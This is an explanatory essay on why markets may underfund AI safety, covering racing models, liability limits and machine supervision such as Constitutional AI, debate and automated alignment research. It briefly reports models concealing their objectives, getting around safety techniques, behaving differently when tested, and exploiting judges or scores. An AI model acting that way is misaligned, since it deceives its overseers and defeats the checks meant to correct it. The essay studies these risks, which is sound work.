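Each row has 100 times as many examples as the one above but saves only a tenth as much. If an example costs $20 and every dollar saved is a dollar of profit, the agency should stop at about 855 examples, because the next one would cost more than it saves. Accidents would still cost the agency 3.4 cents a booking, or about $34,000 in all. So even in a market that works well, buyers won't pay to prevent more accidents once doing so would lose them money.

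Competition moves that point. Tsoy found that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. It ignores their loss when it decides how much to invest, though the loss counts against the industry's total. Per dollar of cost saved, an agency's own profit rises more than the industry's joint profit by a factor of

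(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is also 0.5, each agency will do about 76% more safety training than the five would choose if they decided together.

That is still about 5% below the level that would be best for agencies and travellers combined, since travellers gain from lower prices. If the services were more alike, the agencies would exceed that level too. But more competition doesn't always bring more safety, because adding agencies reduces each one's sales and profits, and so the amount it has reason to spend on training.

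The provider's position is worse because it does not collect the full benefit of its work. Suppose better training by the provider would be worth $10,000 to each of the five agencies, or $50,000 in total. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider can raise its fees by only half of that, $25,000. It will turn down training that costs $30,000, even though the industry as a whole would gain $20,000. The agencies would be better off jointly contributing to the cost, but each bargains separately, after the provider has decided how much to spend.

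This doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. If the agencies add their own training, they will make up for what the provider left out, but doing similar work five times will cost more. If they add none, customers get whatever the provider chose. Tsoy also found that the provider earns and invests more under flat subscriptions than under fees for each use. A fee for each use raises an agency's cost per booking, while a flat subscription doesn't.

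A government could change the result without doing any training itself. In the same formula, fines for accidents would raise b, and subsidies would lower the price of an example. Either doubling b or halving the price would raise the agency's best choice from 855 examples to about 1,360. A legal minimum could also increase investment, but if it were very strict, agencies might not use AI at all, or the provider might be forced out of the market.

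Tsoy limits the analysis to errors with a fairly low impact, which become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. In the basic version, an accident affects the provider only through the fees it can charge. The conclusions are similar in an extension that makes the provider liable. The formula includes only costs that reach the agency, so it omits the hotelier's wasted week. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to travellers.

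Tsoy also assumes that additional safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. Any trade-off between the two is already built into a, so the analysis cannot show whether the alignment tax is negative. The main analysis has only one provider, so nobody can gain by releasing a model before a competitor does. The argument that competition leaves safety work underfunded depends heavily on the possibility of such a gain.

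### What buyers notice and what they pay for

A buyer will pay for better behaviour only if it notices the fault and bears at least some of the cost. Failures of reliability and instruction-following usually meet both conditions. If a travel company's chatbot invents a refund rule every few hundred replies, or keeps discussing legal questions after the company has told it not to, managers will hear about it within days and can threaten to change supplier. Optimists about the market can therefore explain why developers have spent heavily on these problems without being forced to.

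Rare failures are harder for a buyer to notice. Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 replies, and a safer competitor does so once in a million. A travel company that handles 50,000 replies a year has a 61% chance of seeing no such failure in its first year with the worse chatbot, and a 95% chance with the better one. The company would probably still not know which was safer, so it would have no reason to pay extra for the safer one.

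Optimists reply that the developer sees much more than any single customer does. If it serves thousands of such companies, a failure that each of them meets once every two years happens somewhere every day. The developer also pays for faults it finds late. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, and that the company might then have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". This gives the developer a good reason to test early for failures that will eventually come to light, but little reason to test for those that customers never trace back to the model.

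Some faults may escape the developer's notice too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Wang and Soni report that in the September draft Anthropic also described models' awareness of being tested as a significant limit on its ability to assess their safety. If a developer has no way to measure an improvement, it can't advertise it, and customers can't use it to compare products.

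Still, the optimists' best answer on hidden faults is that developers use their own models. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. In the filing, the company warns that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. It would bear these losses itself, so it has a selfish reason to look for hidden faults even if no customer asks. But this incentive reflects only the developer's own expected losses, which may be a small part of the total.

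Harm to outsiders, such as the hotelier, creates the same gap between private and total losses. Optimists reply that such harm often hurts the company too, through lawsuits, bad publicity or new regulation. They add that companies sometimes provide public benefits voluntarily, as Volvo did when it let competitors use its design for the three-point seat belt. The first argument has some force when victims can identify the cause and are numerous or influential enough to make trouble for the company. But lawsuits and regulation are outside pressure, so an optimist who relies on them has partly accepted that buyers will not pay for enough safety on their own.

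In a catastrophe, most of the loss would fall on outsiders. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion a year. The developer and its shareholders can lose at most what the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. On financial grounds, they would pay no more than that to remove the risk. Insurance might not close the gap. Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover such an incident.

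The people who run these companies would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, so an optimist can argue that they have every reason to prevent one. But that reason would be just as strong if no customer ever paid for safety, and it hasn't led them to stop building more capable systems. Nolan reports that Amodei himself puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

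## The view that competition leaves the work underfunded

A company can neglect safety work even if everyone running it wants to avoid a disaster. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk, but that each has reason to cut safety work if it expects its rivals to do the same. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

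Askell, Brundage and Hadfield first explain how other industries avoid underspending on safety. If a company and its customers both know how dangerous a product is, and nobody else gets hurt, the company should spend about the right amount on safety. Where customers lack information or outsiders get hurt, liability law and regulation can raise spending to that level. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures.

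These protections are weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a model for dangers, and developers and regulators have trouble measuring them too. A developer that faces strict rules can move to another country. If progress is very fast, one company might gain an enormous lead before customers stop buying or a court reaches a verdict.

Competition can leave safety work underfunded for four reasons. The price of an AI product does not include the harm it does to outsiders. Rivals use a company's safety findings without paying for them. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent harms that would cost more than that. Time spent on safety can also put a company behind its rivals.

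### Harm to outsiders

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of a woman without her consent. She suffers the psychological and social harm, which adds nothing to the cost of developing the product. According to the report, companies are likely to have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is difficult to trace.

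The hotelier whose guests cancelled their payments is in a similar position. Suppose the same fault costs 10,000 hoteliers $300 each, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The fix would save the hoteliers $3 million, but the developer would receive none of it. A hotelier who wanted compensation would have to prove that the chatbot caused the cancellation, then work out whether to blame the model's developer, the firm that built the chatbot, the travel company or the guest. She probably won't try for $300. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harms that so many parties could have caused.

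Similarly, a court might buy software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, but the defendants suffer if its predictions are biased. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield add that AI could harm future generations, who cannot boycott or sue anyone.

### Safety findings as a public good

Published safety research is close to a public good, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. Suppose a new testing method would cost $30 million to develop and would save each of five developers $10 million. Together they would save $50 million, but no single developer will spend $30 million to save $10 million. Each would rather wait for another to pay. Keeping the method secret wouldn't help, since the developer would still save only $10 million. Tsoy found a related problem between a provider and its customers, where the provider may invest too little because it collects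 only part of the benefit.

The argument is weaker if one developer is much larger than the others. If the method would save that developer $35 million, it would pay the whole $30 million cost itself, and the rest would benefit for free. The five could also contribute $6 million each, and they may have little reason to refuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some safety advances give a company hardly any competitive edge, so rivals can share them, as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends joint safety research. But no company is eager to pay alone for a finding that gives it no competitive edge, so somebody has to organise the sharing before the research happens.

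A shortage of research is only part of the problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Free-riding on research cannot explain those incidents, because the developers could already have used the methods. Something else must have stopped them, such as a lack of time or the fact that the losses would fall on others.

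### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion can buy a measure that cuts the chance of a $5 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points. To society, the measure is worth

0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

To the owners, who can lose no more than the company, the measure is worth at most

0.001 × $800 billion = $0.8 billion

If the measure costs $2 billion, the owners will turn it down, although society would gain $3 billion from it. Even a perfect court could not close this gap, because the $0.8 billion is already based on the company having to hand over everything it owned. For harms below $800 billion, full liability would give the owners the right incentive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore expect companies to give too little weight to rare, extreme cases in particular.

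The same limit discourages work that would make a catastrophe smaller. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening and an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, the system is worth $4 billion to society. It is worth nothing to the company's owners, because the company would be bankrupt either way.

Small companies have even less to lose. The measure in the example is worth at most $10 million to the owners of a start-up worth $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure to survive as well as dominate the market. If a start-up will run out of money without a new release, it has very little to lose by releasing too early.

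### Racing to the precipice

A monopolist would also ignore the hotelier, and its owners would also have limited assets, but it would have less reason to hurry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that OpenAI's charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

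c − s

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

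In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower, and their enmity is 1. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the follower could win with any safety level below 0.7. The leader would respond by cutting its own precautions, the follower would cut further, and so on. The follower gives up only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.3, because even with no precautions the follower could then only match the leader's score of 0.6. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

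At an enmity of 0.5, the follower gives up sooner. If the leader's safety is 0.6, the follower can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting it win. To win instead, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.3. The leader can therefore stay at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The more capable team wins in both cases, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, so the racing only makes the winner's AI more dangerous.

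The teams might also know only their own capabilities, or not even those. Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might assign, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
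| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The 50% figure comes from two ignorant teams that both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by a point. Winning is worth 0.5, so this would raise its expected payoff by half a point. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and in that case it would now face an extra point of risk, which would lower its expected payoff by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

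The danger shown in the table rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Less obviously, it also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will take fewer precautions, and so will a leader that knows its rival is close, while teams without this knowledge take moderate precautions.

The danger falls as µ rises, because a high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With two teams at full enmity who know everything, doubling µ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. When µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can even reduce the danger slightly, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

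In experiments, people also take risks to win. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose unsafe development even when it was most likely to cost them everything, and those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The company in front then wins 100, whereas no company can earn more than 2.4 in a single round. Unsafe choices increase the risk that a company loses all its winnings, but the loss never spreads to its rival. The game therefore involved no harm to outsiders, and people still risked their own winnings. A chief executive might be more careful than someone playing for points.

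*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of developers ignoring the harm their speed causes one another. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, with a 4% chance. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference between these outcomes to the prize and the rest to the ignored harm. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the prize's share falls to 44%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

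In the scenario, if every developer raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25% and kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Slowing down helps much more, because safety research has longer to build up before each new level of capability. Gan also found that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead by hurrying. Sharing safety findings, by contrast, weakens the incentive to fund them. In practice, developers publish late and keep some of their research private.

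### When everyone would share the disaster

Fear of a catastrophe may not slow developers down, even though they would suffer in it too. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams race even though a disaster would leave all of them with nothing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy first.

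Two rivals are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. It costs I to deploy, is worth V to whoever deploys first, and has a chance π of being safe. If it is unsafe, each rival loses D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

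Suppose V is $500 billion, I is $100 billion, π is 80% and D is $5 trillion. Each rival would lose an average of $700 billion by deploying first and $1 trillion by letting the other deploy, so each tries to deploy first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for all the cases in which going first loses money on average but still beats coming second. With these figures for I, π and D, the region covers values of V from $125 billion to $1.375 trillion. A worse disaster makes the region larger. If the disaster would cost each rival $10 trillion, the upper limit rises to $2.625 trillion and the lower limit stays the same.

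A company that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, going first reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × $5 trillion, or $500 billion. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It is larger than the $100 billion cost of deployment, so the company would go first even if its system earned nothing.

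The disaster drops out of each side's calculation only because each assumes that the other will deploy regardless. If both waited, each would get zero instead of losing $700 billion. Tan contrasts this result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the expected cost of misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. The RAND model assumes that the companies have not yet started racing, whereas Tan's assumes that they are already near the end of the race.

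Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on the following quantities:

- α, how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit
- β, how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit
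- g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed
- the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these limits, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint.

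With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where two evenly matched firms would both do better by slowing down together. But if its rival always races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5%. In this model, a larger shared risk favours restraint, but in the middle range each firm also has to believe that its rival will slow down in response.

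Askell, Brundage and Hadfield express the same dependence on trust with a simple game. Suppose being careful is worth 10 to a company if its rival is careful and 0 if the rival is careless. Being careless is worth 8 against a careful rival and 4 against a careless one. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, care pays when

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two-thirds. If carelessness against a careful rival were worth 12, care would never pay, however much the companies trusted each other.

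Trust also depends on whether companies can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more knowledge led to worse outcomes. This is probably because the teams in that paper choose their precautions only once, so they can use knowledge only to decide whether to gamble, while firms that keep watching each other can also use it to match a rival's restraint.

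### Reputation, slack and useful safety work

Companies also have reasons to guard against harms far smaller than a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the remark that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. A scandal that took 5% off the value of an $800 billion developer would cost its owners $40 billion. Testing that cut the chance of such a scandal by ten percentage points would be worth $4 billion to them, five times as much as the measure against the $5 trillion harm. Concern for their reputation can therefore lead companies to fund a lot of work on failures that are likely and easy to see.

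An anonymous expert in the same study expected competition to push firms to release models even when they privately thought enormous harm was probable. A company also spends less on this work when the public blames the whole industry for a failure, since the careless company then bears only part of the damage. But a shared reputation gives companies a reason to police each other. American nuclear operators have an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield report that this body has a better record than a similar scheme among chemical companies, possibly because a government regulator can impose penalties.

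A company may also be far enough ahead to slow down without losing. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would allow the leader to take every precaution. Tan expects a developer to ignore competitive pressure if it can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. But such a lead may not last, and Anthropic has warned its investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow. A follower that sees the leader about to win might also release an unsafe system in desperation.

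Being first may be worth less than the racing models assume. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that later entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages sometimes outweigh those of going first. They say they are analysing more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Finally, the racing argument can hold even if safety work makes development faster, as some of it does. Behavioural training turned GPT-3 into a product that people preferred, and no developer would skip it to save time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield assume only that safety work adds less speed than something else the company could buy. Suppose $10 million spent on better testing would save a developer a week by catching faults early, while $10 million of extra computing would save two weeks. A developer in a hurry would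 buy the computing.

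## The view that machines must do most of the supervising

Even a company that wanted to pay for thorough oversight might not find enough people to do it. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million 16-hour tasks a day, and each takes four hours to check. Checking them all would take four million hours a day, or 500,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Mercor's network of roughly 100,000 contractors, all working full time, could cover a fifth of that. If the agents' output doubled, the developer would need another 500,000 people, many of them experts.

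People who start from this sort of arithmetic conclude that no realistic budget would pay for enough human attention. They want people to set the principles and AI systems to apply them. For example, someone at the travel company would decide that its chatbot may explain refund rules but must not predict who would win a lawsuit, and a model would judge every reply by that rule.

According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher on the blog Windows on Theory, developers have arguably already gone beyond what people can reliably supervise at scale. The post says alignment has kept improving anyway and links this to the use of models to monitor other models. Such monitoring works only while the models do not scheme or collude much. The post presents its claims as intuitions, not measurements.

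### Constitutional AI

Anthropic tried an extreme version of the idea early on. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote two sets of 16 short principles, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. The team started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests meant to provoke bad answers. When one asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. A program then told the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the model wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against hacking. Each request went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting.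 The team then trained a base model on the rewritten answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful.

In the second stage, AI feedback replaced human judgments about harm. The new model wrote two answers to each request. Another model read both along with a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It then estimated the probability that each answer was the better one. This produced 182,831 comparisons. The rest of the method was the same as RLHF.

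Contractors found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it lost little of its helpfulness. It also almost never evaded a question. Anthropic's earlier chatbots often had, because contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. With a constitution, Anthropic could correct that by rewriting a sentence and running the training again, instead of collecting a new set of human comparisons.

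People still did a lot of the work. The training used 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were. Contractors wrote about 42,000 of the provocative requests and made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished models.

### The price and quality of AI feedback

Bai and colleagues did not directly compare AI feedback with human feedback. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did. They started from a model that had learned only by imitation, gave one copy RLHF and another the same training with a larger model's judgments, and asked people to evaluate the answers:

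| Result | After AI feedback | After human feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two sets of summaries directly, they preferred each about half the time. Part of the improvement over the starting model came from writing longer summaries. After Lee and colleagues corrected for length, the figures in the first row were 59% and 61%.

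They estimated that an AI judgment cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI price covers asking the model twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the order tends to affect which answer a model picks. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI system.

At these prices, Anthropic's 182,831 comparisons would have cost about $11,000 by machine and $122,000 by hand, a difference that a frontier developer would hardly notice. The saving would matter far more if the alternative were an expert at $86 a comparison, but Lee and colleagues tested only judgments of short conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. Their experiment therefore shows that AI can replace people at judgments that people make easily, but the case for machine supervision rests on work that is hard for people to judge.

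Anthropic's 16 principles have since grown into the long constitution it published in January 2026, and models now carry out parts of the training itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the behavioural training of a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes its models and their tests, does not mention this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that needs minimal human intervention to correct faults such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

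### Critiques and debate

Some researchers would rather use AI to help people judge than to replace them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work that is too long or difficult for them to check unaided.

One such method is to have a second model critique the first one's work. After the travel chatbot has corresponded with an airline for a fortnight, the critic might report that the letter of 9 May gave up the customer's right to appeal. A person can confirm this by reading one letter instead of forty. The method assumes that confirming a fault is much easier than finding it, and that the critic finds the faults that matter. If the critic misses the worst one, the person may trust the chatbot's work more than before.

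Google DeepMind ran a good recent experiment on this kind of help, although it used a simpler task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The team ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3%.

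People therefore reduced the error rate from 12.3% to 8.7% by looking at only 15% of the sentences. But when they also saw the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. A critique usually includes a verdict and an explanation, so the experiment supports giving people more limited help than a critique. Even this limited help stopped working as people improved with practice. Jain and colleagues also mention CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

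In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them. The method assumes that a true answer is easier to defend to the judge than a false one. It can fail if a debater exploits the judge's prejudices or makes an argument too tangled for the opponent to show the mistake in it.

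*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

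The two debaters each had three turns of about 100 words. Reading all 600 words takes perhaps three minutes, which costs $5 at $100 an hour, compared with $400 for the four-hour check of a 16-hour task. If debate worked on such tasks, human oversight could stay affordable. But an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants' accuracy started low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the subject. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy to 65.3%, which still left about a third of the verdicts wrong.

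Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight and doubtful for fully automated supervision. However, both models were still right far more often than the people were, so debate may improve people's judgement and still leave them less accurate than AI judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 paper, also reports higher accuracy for AI judges, in this case on claims about COVID-19. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% after a debate, while the people themselves scored 70.1%.

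Carro and colleagues also did not train any models on the judges' verdicts. In other 2026 work they review, training through debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored, but in one experiment the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Automated alignment research

Someone also has to work out how to correct the faults that supervision finds. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

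The ten target failures were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealed uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, obeying jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection), and reward hacking, which means exploiting the measure of a goal instead of doing what the user wants. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

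(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 85% on a test would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve on several public tests at once, without seeing the questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on another test the agents did not know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

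For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the chips for training, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

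Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of the researchers' ideas.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. The winning method's score is probably a little too high, since the best of 150 noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

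Methods that work in experiments can fail to help in production. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. For about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

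The August study was closer to real use. In 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had missed most of its usual alignment training. The released Opus 4.8 reaches 72%. The agent used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. If Anthropic is comparing numbers of examples, the usual procedure uses about 36 million. Both percentages cover only the ten failures, so the rest of the usual training may well have been useful in other ways.

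### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do when there is no score to improve. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues had used. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to chips for experiments. The original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

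The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired broken software and run hundreds of experiments without human help, but their judgment was much worse. They abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. But it listed fundamental faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

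Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Opus 4.8 did well when a numerical score measured its success and badly when it had to judge that for itself, and Anthropic concedes that most alignment problems have no such score. Windows on Theory welcomes AI monitors, but it too doubts that AI can take over alignment research. The post expects this research to need many rounds of experiments, while developers keep using AI where more is at stake.

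### Checking the checker

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. Whether errors are random or systematic can matter more than how often they occur. If contractors prefer the reckless reply A in 16% of comparisons, for no consistent reason, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons will still learn that B is better. An AI judge might be right 95% of the time but always prefer A when the customer has booked a package holiday. Its feedback would teach the chatbot to mislead every such customer.

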